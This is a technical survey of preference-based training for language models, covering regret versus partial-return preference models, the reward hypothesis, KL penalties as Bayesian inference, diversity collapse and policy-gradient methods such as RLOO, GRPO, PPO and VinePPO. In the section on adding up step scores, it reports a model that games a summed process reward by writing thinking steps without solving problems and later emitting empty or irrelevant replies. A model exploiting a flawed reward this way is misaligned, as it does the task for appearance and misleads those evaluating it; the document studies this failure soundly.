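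They tested this explanation on 90 small gridworlds with simulated regret-based choices, in 1,080 runs that varied the number of comparisons, the segment length and the noise. The two ways of using the scores performed differently in only 75 runs. The loop hypothesis correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them, and in the other two, both were close to optimal. When they shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored exactly zero, the difference disappeared in all 90 gridworlds.

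Text has no loops because a prefix never recurs, but the same kind of error could still bias when a response ends. A policy that maximises the sum of token scores would tend to keep writing if the best available token usually scores slightly above zero, because each additional token adds to the total, and to stop early if it usually scores slightly below zero.

Knox and colleagues apply their argument to the training of ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow, Llama 2 and other chatbots. These systems hold conversations over many turns, but their developers trained them to maximise the score of each reply separately, which amounts to a discount factor of zero between turns. This is hard to justify under the partial-return reading, because rewards in a sequential task should accumulate. It makes sense under the regret reading, because an annotator who prefers one reply has already considered how it will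 affect the rest of the conversation. The training code is the same under either interpretation of the score.

### Where the two models disagree about text

In this argument, Knox and colleagues treat an entire reply as one action. They treat choosing the tokens within the reply as a separate problem, and take no position on whether to solve it with reinforcement learning. Their result therefore doesn't justify picking each token by the reward model's score of the text so far. It would support choosing tokens without looking ahead only if the scores were optimal advantages for individual tokens, and comparisons of whole replies don't directly provide those.

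The two models also make identical predictions for complete responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same state $x$, and if the episode ends with the response, no reward follows either one. The regret score is then $R(x, y) - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels when the two responses are compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between preference models effectively collapse in the single-step comparisons used in most language-model training.

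The disagreement returns when annotators compare unfinished text. In the earlier two-token example, Ac is worth 2, Ad is worth −2, and both responses that begin with B are worth 1. The table gives the predicted share of people who choose the option beginning with A.

| Comparison | Partial return | Regret | Score includes the average ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, unfinished | 50% | 73% | 27% |
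| Ac or Bc, finished | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the last column, the annotator expects the reference model to finish the text, which is a case of Marklund and Van Roy's model. All three predictions agree for finished responses. For unfinished ones, the prediction depends on whether the annotator looks ahead and, if so, on who they expect to write the rest. A developer who collects preferences over partial responses has to settle both points before interpreting the data.

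The same difficulty arises in conversations, where a reply can be complete before the conversation is. An annotator comparing a clarifying question with a direct guess may prefer the guess if they judge only the immediate result, but may prefer the question if they consider the next few turns. Whether training should also extend over several turns is a separate question.

### When preferences fit a sum of rewards

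Regret and partial return both assume that a reward function lies behind people's choices. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton formulated, is the broader claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what preferences must be like for this to hold. They begin with four conditions from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which concern preferences between gambles over outcomes:

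- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility $u$ for each complete history whose expected value ranks the gambles. For language models, that utility is a score for the whole response, so the whole-response bandit can use it directly as the reward. The score can be turned into a sum by defining the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $t$ the new step. This reward depends on the entire history, which the token-level MDP allows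 because its state contains the whole prefix.

A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It holds when placing a step $t$ in front of any history $h$ changes the utility according to

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

The step may add a fixed amount and may reduce the weight of what follows, but it can't change which continuation is better. Language easily breaks this condition. On its own, "the Earth orbits the Sun" is a better statement than "the Sun orbits the Earth". After the opening "The following claim is false:", the second statement is the better one, and no allowed value of $\gamma(t)$ can produce this reversal. A token's reward must therefore depend on the text before it.

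The first four conditions can fail as well. A developer might want the most helpful policy whose average rate of risky replies stays under a limit. Bowling and colleagues use an example with four possible outcomes to show that constrained goals like this violate independence and continuity. A group of annotators can also violate transitivity even when no individual does. If three people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single score can reproduce all three majorities.

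### Adding up the scores of steps

Even when some sum of rewards represents a preference, adding up a convenient set of scores may not. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran into this with a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. They trained it on human labels of whether each step was correct. They then used its scores to train language models in two ways, with the return of a response being either the sum of its step scores or the lowest one:

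$$G_{\text{sum}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n, \qquad G_{\min} = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

One response from their training runs has three steps of preliminary thinking, then six steps of solution, and its answer is wrong. The first two columns of numbers below follow this example. The last column shows how much each step changes the lowest score so far.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Change in lowest score so far |
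|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | 0.97 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.22 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −1.28 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.17 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Total | 2.54 | | −0.70 |

The rewards for the wrong solution sum to 2.54, but they would have summed to 2.71 if it had stopped after the third step. Training on the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, and the model learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem. If the minimum is used instead, the whole response scores −0.70. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version of the minimum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. Training with this version made all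 nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction for the first incorrect step.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. Before this training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. Adding rewards for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse. Training with the minimum step score reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the minimum step score with rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

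Using the minimum step score as the reward also has a weakness. At training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The minimum probably contributes too, because adding a step can never raise it, so the model gets no extra reward for finishing the problem.

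The last column of the table adds up to the minimum, so it is an instance of Bowling and colleagues' construction. The mistake was therefore to treat scores of whether each step looked correct as measures of how much each step contributed, not to sum rewards. The minimum suits mathematics, the source of all of Cheng and colleagues' evidence, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. But one weak sentence in a letter or a summary may do little damage.

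### How people judge long responses and conversations

Studies of how people weigh the parts of a long text are less conclusive, but people often favour length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with the ratings they gave to AI responses. Response length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Relevance and coherence also mattered, while markers of caution had almost no association. People might favour longer responses because they add up the good points or because they use length as a quick sign of effort. The association is consistent with both explanations.

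*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a text's overall quality is the sum of the quality of its parts. Its annotators evaluated texts of known quality levels, either by comparing two directly or by awarding points on an expert-written rubric. Direct comparison recovered the quality levels better and took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the rubric. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so rubric scores often did not reflect a difference that readers could see in the whole text. However, direct comparison may have done better partly because of differences in length. By the paper's estimate, length accounts for about 66% of direct comparison's advantage over chance.

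A single bad reply can substantially lower a person's rating of a whole conversation. *SENSE-7* (2025) collected 695 conversations, averaging about ten turns, in which people rated the empathy of chatbots, including a GPT-4 system. Conversations with at least one poor turn were rated 0.66 lower overall, a larger difference than the 0.35 to 0.47 between the reference chatbot and the others. Reply length had no significant effect. The result gives some support to the idea that people rate a conversation by its worst turn, but it doesn't rule out that they average over all the turns, since conversations with a poor turn may have been worse throughout.

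Two older studies found that later turns count more toward the overall rating of a conversation. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), ratings of later turns tended to predict the final rating better, possibly because people remembered those turns better. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found the same pattern. In that study, the average of the turn ratings matched the overall ratings of outside readers, who could go back over the text, reasonably well. It did not match those of the people who had taken part in the conversation, who could not go back over it. Both studies used chatbots far weaker than current ones, but better models would not remove a limit on human memory.

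*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a closer match in mental-health conversations, where average scores for individual turns closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn with only the preceding user message for context, so the result applies to an AI judge's scores and may not hold for human judgements. Scoring turns this way also misses problems that only the earlier conversation reveals, such as a reply that contradicts advice from five turns before.

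## Maximising reward or matching a target distribution

Even if people's comparisons amount to a single score for each response, whether a model should write only the best-scoring response or a range of good ones is still an open question. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this choice, and that fine-tuning should match the model to a chosen distribution over responses.

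### Collapse onto the best response

A policy's expected reward is the average score of its responses, weighted by how often it produces each one. This average can't exceed the highest score, so a policy reaches the maximum only by putting all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with three responses, two that people like almost equally and one that they strongly dislike. The reward maximiser always produces the slightly better of the two liked responses.

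Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration during training would not prevent it, because the optimum is the same however training finds it. A perfect reward model would not prevent it either. They argue that a language model should not write only one response, even if that response is the best. A single good output may be enough for a translation or a summary, but they consider the full distribution useful there too. Its probabilities show how uncertain the model is, and combining several samples often gives a better answer than taking the most probable one.

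### The penalty as a Bayesian update

With the KL penalty, the best policy is the reweighted reference model $\pi^*$, and any other policy's penalised reward is lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Maximising penalised reward therefore means minimising that divergence, so it is a form of distribution matching.

To read $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, take the reference model as the prior. Let $O$ be the event that a response is acceptable, with probability $\exp(R(x, y)/\beta)$. (This requires rewards of at most zero, which subtracting a constant ensures.) Bayes' rule then gives

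$$p(y \mid x, O) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(O \mid x, y)}{p(O \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)} = \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

For example, the reward could be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive, so a response with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its weight relative to one that is certain to be. With $\beta = 0.1$, it keeps $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, as if ten independent judges all had to approve it.

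As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, the equivalence was already known in research on control as inference. Korbak and colleagues add the advice to separate the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to reach it. A developer who wants no swear words can define the target as the reference model with responses containing them removed. The developer can then approximate that target by training the model, or by discarding samples that contain swear words and drawing again. If the results are disappointing, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

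They argue against reinforcement learning by attributing the success of RLHF to the divergence term. Reward maximisation degenerates without that term, while generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence but is not reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to reward maximisation with a divergence penalty.

### Three replies

One reply is that penalised reward is still a reinforcement learning objective, since each token's share of the penalty can count as a reward. Korbak and colleagues accept that the objective can be rewritten this way, but object that this doesn't explain why anyone should choose a reward that changes with the policy. The two descriptions give every policy the same score, up to a constant, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. However, reinforcement learning extends more naturally to a model that calls tools or talks with people,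 where the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the best policy.

Another reply is that the penalty is a safeguard. On this view the ideal policy is deterministic and picks the output that looks best given what it knows. During training, the penalty keeps the model trying varied responses and prevents it from moving so far that the reward model's scores become unreliable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading but reports evidence consistent with this reply. An explicit penalty often gives similar results to stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model, and early stopping doesn't aim at any particular posterior. The case for a lasting penalty is stronger if people will never be able to judge some outputs reliably, or if the model's purpose is to predict the world, since the distribution learned from human text then has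 value of its own.

The last reply is to reward diversity directly. Staying close to the reference model is an indirect way to get, for example, ten different drafts. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies the quality of each response by its distance from the others in its group. An optional term rewards distance from the reference model's responses, the reverse of a KL penalty. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that training should aim for a good set of candidates when software will search through many of them. Neither proposal relies only on a fixed score for each response.

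### What a score for each response can't express

Suppose a model simulates coin flips and should say "heads" half the time. If it says "heads" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\, R(\text{heads}) + (1 - p)\, R(\text{tails})$$

This is a straight line in $p$. With equal rewards every $p$ is equally good, including always saying "heads", and with unequal rewards the best $p$ is 0 or 1, so no choice of rewards makes one half the unique optimum. The same holds for any number of responses, because expected reward is linear in their probabilities. If a person is indifferent between heads and tails but prefers an even mixture to either one, their preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition.

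Scoring pairs of samples removes the limit. If two coin flips earn a reward of 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, the expected reward is $2p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of heads. This reward is highest at $p = 1/2$. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves more generally that a group reward with a dissimilarity term is quadratic in the policy.

Sometimes the goal is to match a stated distribution rather than to increase variety. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should describe rain in 70% of its sampled scenarios. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that restoring diversity is no substitute for this kind of matching. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into categories and rewards each one based on its category's target share and current share of the group. In the simplest version, the reward is the target share minus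 the current share. With a 70% target for rain, if nine of ten samples describe rain, each of those nine gets −0.2 and the dry one gets +0.2. The same text can therefore receive a different reward in a group with a different mix of responses.

A KL penalty also makes the objective curved, but the resulting spread depends on the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every $\beta$. If "heads" and "tails" have equal rewards and the reference model outputs "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" 10%, so does the optimal policy. An even split requires an extra reward of $\beta \log 9$ for "tails", or 0.22 when $\beta = 0.1$. The paper's method adds such bonuses to good responses that the reference model rarely writes. With a KL penalty,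 a reward for single responses can therefore produce any distribution over responses the reference model can write. But the developer has to calculate that reward from the desired distribution, and the reward no longer measures how good each response is.

### Why splitting the objective by token doesn't help

Token rewards in an MDP add up to one number per response, so their expected sum is still linear in the distribution over responses. A separate objective for each token can be nonlinear, for instance if it includes a bonus for spreading probability over many next tokens. But it measures that spread only at a single prefix. Suppose half of a model's stories should end happily. The model could meet this goal by making happy and sad endings equally likely at every prefix. If half its stories open at sea, it could also meet the goal by ending all of those happily and the rest sadly. An objective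 at one prefix doesn't measure how stories with other prefixes end.

Matching next-token probabilities reproduces a target distribution if the right probabilities are available at every prefix, for example from a teacher model. A preference for half of the endings to be happy doesn't specify those probabilities.

Variety in wording can rise as variety in content falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. For stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

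### Where models lose diversity

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much each training stage changed semantic diversity. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
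|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

In this model family, reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety. Most of it came earlier in training, and in the Think version it came from imitating reasoning written by two teacher models. This weakens the 2022 argument, because Korbak and colleagues themselves count supervised training as divergence minimisation, which preserves variety only if the target distribution is varied.

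Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on a coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark. Diversity alone is also not a sign of quality. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the other two versions.

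Reinforcement learning can still sharply narrow the range of a model's outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues started from versions of Qwen3-4B that used five languages about equally in their solutions. After training on correctness alone, the model wrote mostly in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and shifted towards Spanish on another. These runs included a KL penalty of strength 0.04. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the optimal policy at that strength is nearly the starting model with its wrong answers removed. If two equally common languages had accuracies of 90% and 80%, their shares under that policy would be 53% and 47%. The concentration on one language therefore probably reflects the training process more than the optimal policy. Rewarding the requested mixture of languages brought their shares close to the targets, but accuracy across the mathematics and programming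 tests was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary gradient ascent, the update for each response is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common responses gain faster than equally good rare ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Removing the wrong answer while keeping the ratio between the correct ones would leave them at 60% and 40%. Under the paper's equations with no penalty, they instead reach about 82% and 17% by the time the wrong answer falls to 1%.

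The paper overstates how inevitable collapse is when it says that no choice of optimiser or penalty can prevent it. A KL penalty changes the optimum, and an update without the extra factor of probability would keep the correct answers at 60 to 40. The paper's remedy is to divide the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs in the group.

The target distribution can also be narrow itself. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two equally common responses about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Training that reached this optimum, as intended, would produce a model with almost no variety in its responses.

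### Distribution matching in practice

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present distribution matching as an alternative to reward maximisation. Their method learns an estimate of $\log Z(x)$ along with the policy and minimises

$$\left(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \frac{R(x, y)}{\beta} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)^2$$

This expression is zero for every response exactly when the policy is $\pi^*$, so it has the same target as maximising penalised reward. But the version used in training divides the log-probabilities by the length of the response to keep training stable, so the same reward changes the probability of a long response more than that of a short one.

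A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024 averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO, and 38.3% with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of others in a sampled group. A judge model rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. But the methods differ in more than their objectives. In a smaller model, removing FlowRL's correction for samples from a slightly older policy cut its average from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's 32.5%. Sinha and colleagues found that on a simple grid with several equally good outcomes, both FlowRL and GRPO collapsed onto a single outcome.

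### Recipes without the intended penalty

Some recent training recipes set $\beta$ to zero, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, shrinking $\beta$ towards zero brings the optimal policy closer to the reference model with wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of correct answers unchanged. At exactly zero, the objective no longer contains a prior, so the Bayesian reading doesn't apply. Every distribution over correct answers is then equally good, and the outcome depends on the starting point and the update rule.

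Kruszewski and colleagues instead train the model directly towards the filtered reference model, using an adjustable divergence. At one end of its range, the divergence mainly penalises responses outside the target, and at the other it mainly penalises missing parts of the target. In tests on computer-checked proofs, training at the first end succeeded most often on a single attempt, while training at the second solved the most problems within 256 attempts.

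Including a penalty in the code doesn't guarantee the Bayesian reading either. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the gradient of the whole-response penalty has two parts. One is the direct change in the penalty at each prefix, and the other comes from each token's effect on which prefixes follow. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the training loss in a way that omits the second part, so the penalty acts as a separate objective for each token even though the reward still applies to the whole response. In experiments on models from 2024, Shah and colleagues found that this version trained stably, but counting the penalty as part of the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models.

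## Training every token on one final reward

Preference training usually has only one reward, given for the finished response, to adjust the probability of every token. The standard method applies that reward to all the tokens alike. On average, this gives the same update as weighting each token by its true advantage, even though a correct solution can contain useless steps and a wrong one can be sound until its last line. However, the updates are noisier, and the main training methods differ mostly in how they reduce that noise.

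### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the language model. Changing them changes the probability of each response but not its reward, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second step uses $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns a sum over all possible responses into an average over sampled ones. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient becomes

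$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$. For each sampled token, the software computes the change in weights that would make the token more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward of the whole response. A KL penalty fits in by replacing $R$ with $R - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, because the extra term from differentiating the penalty averages to zero.

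That term vanishes because the probabilities at a prefix always sum to one, so $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. For the same reason, subtracting a number from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the number doesn't depend on the token chosen. One such number is $V^\pi(s_t)$, the value of the prefix when the current policy writes the rest. And if the final reward is averaged over everything the current policy might write after $y_t$, the result is $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$. Together these give

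$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

with $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$. Han and Hu use this identity to justify training on the final reward when advantages are hard to estimate. A good token loses probability whenever it turns up in a bad response, but over many samples the gains and losses add up to its advantage.

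The earlier two-token example shows how noisy this is. The responses Ac, Ad, Bc and Bd have rewards of 2, −2, 1 and 1, and the policy produces each a quarter of the time. The table shows how each sampled response updates the log-odds of opening with A.

| Sampled response | Weight: reward | Weight: reward minus the mean | Weight: true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Ad | −1.00 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
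| Bc | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bd | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |

All three weights give the same average update, but with the raw reward, the update from a single sample can easily point the wrong way. For example, the sample Ac makes A more likely because its second token was lucky. Subtracting the mean reward barely helps here, while using the true advantage removes the noise. When a thousand-token response is trained on its final reward, the update for each token includes noise from all the others.

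The average update makes A less likely, although the best policy for $\beta = 1$ opens with A 58% of the time. Making A less likely is correct for the current policy, because it follows A with d half the time, which makes A the worse opening. The same training also makes c more likely after A. Once c follows A more than 75% of the time, A becomes the better opening and the average update makes it more likely.

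### One baseline for the whole response

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, applies the formula directly. To reduce the noise it subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward over training so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The baseline estimates how well the current policy does on this prompt, which matters when some prompts are much easier than others. It doesn't depend on response $i$, so the gradient stays unbiased.

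GRPO uses the same idea with two changes. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it averages over the tokens of each response. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes the term

$$J_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\, \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\Big), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GRPO sums these terms over the response, divides by the response's length $|y_i|$, and averages over the $G$ responses in the group. It usually also includes a KL penalty. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. Clipping stops the update for a token once its ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction. PPO has the same clipped objective, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of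 RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the two methods as differing only in how they construct $\hat{A}$.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes both of GRPO's divisions and calls the result Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the RLOO gradient by $(G-1)/G$. If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, RLOO gives the correct response a weight of 1 and each of the others −0.33. Dr. GRPO gives 0.75 and −0.25, and GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Han and Hu also point out that the baseline with the least noise differs from the mean reward by giving more influence to responses with large gradients, which tend to be the long ones.

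In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for treating the response as a single action in preference training. They saw no need to model unfinished responses, because the reward model scores only complete text and the chosen token determines the next prefix. They also argued that noise matters less than in other reinforcement learning, because training starts from a capable model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. A robot controller, by contrast, may start from random behaviour.

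Their experiments used Pythia-6.9B and the first Llama-7B, which are now far out of date, but did train them on human preferences. One dataset contained summaries (TL;DR) and the other contained helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Method | What it subtracts from the reward | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
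|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | mean of the other samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | learned value of each prefix | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | learned values, also used in place of later rewards | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The second and third rows give the closest comparison between the bandit and MDP formulations, and they differ by at most 3 points. This suggests that learning a value for each prefix added little, though accurate values might still help. The much larger gap between RLOO and PPO has other possible causes. RLOO drew four samples per prompt. The PPO model in the last column also wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so its training had probably gone wrong.

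### Values for each prefix

PPO's critic predicts the value $\hat{V}$ of each prefix under the current policy. Without discounting, PPO estimates the advantage of token $t$ from the surprises that follow it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the change in expected return from adding one token to the prefix. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only this change, so it has little noise but includes the critic's errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the actual remaining reward minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, and a bad critic makes the update noisier without changing its average. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms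 that the bias from critic errors disappears from its error bound at $\lambda = 1$, as long as the responses come from the current policy.

Ahmadian and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ with Llama-7B on the dialogue data. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so relying on the critic did more harm than good.

A critic can also appear accurate but fail to provide the information training needs. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined PPO critics on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which normally indicates good training. The researchers then measured the true value of each intermediate step by having the policy finish the solution 256 times. At best, the critic for DeepSeekMath 7B came within 0.05 of the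 true value 65% of the time. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. This could happen if the critic mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, which explains much of the variation in returns but doesn't help to choose between two steps in the same solution.

VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. A text generator can restart from any prefix, which most environments in reinforcement learning don't allow, so the current policy simply writes $K$ new endings from each step. Their average reward estimates the value of the prefix:

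$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{ending } k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

These estimates are unbiased for any $K$, and a larger $K$ makes them less noisy. With the usual $K = 9$, a prefix that leads to a correct answer half the time gets an estimate that is typically off by 0.17. To save computation, all tokens in one reasoning step share one advantage. The new endings are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

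In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings and changed only the advantage estimates. With this method, RhoMath 1.1B, a small mathematics model, reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. DeepSeekMath 7B needed 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. Each step took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one, so the gain came from better updates. VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy on both benchmarks, ahead of GRPO and RLOO. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated extra endings, so the timed comparison with PPO is the fairer one.

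This is the best direct evidence that accurate credit for individual steps can speed up learning, but it comes from models released by early 2024 and problems with checkable answers. The method doesn't require checkable answers, since a reward model could score each new ending, but that model's errors would then affect the estimated values too. Long reasoning also takes more computation. A response with ten steps needs about 90 extra endings, which together contain roughly 45 times as much text as the response.

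### One learned value for each prompt

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the bandit formulation for long reasoning, treating the whole response as one action. Its critic takes only the prompt as input and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token in the response then receives the same weight, $R - \hat{V}(x)$, which is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. The method needs only one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group, and the critic can be much smaller than the policy.

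The experiments trained two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model in early 2025. Each score is the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO, 1.5B critic | | 58.56 |

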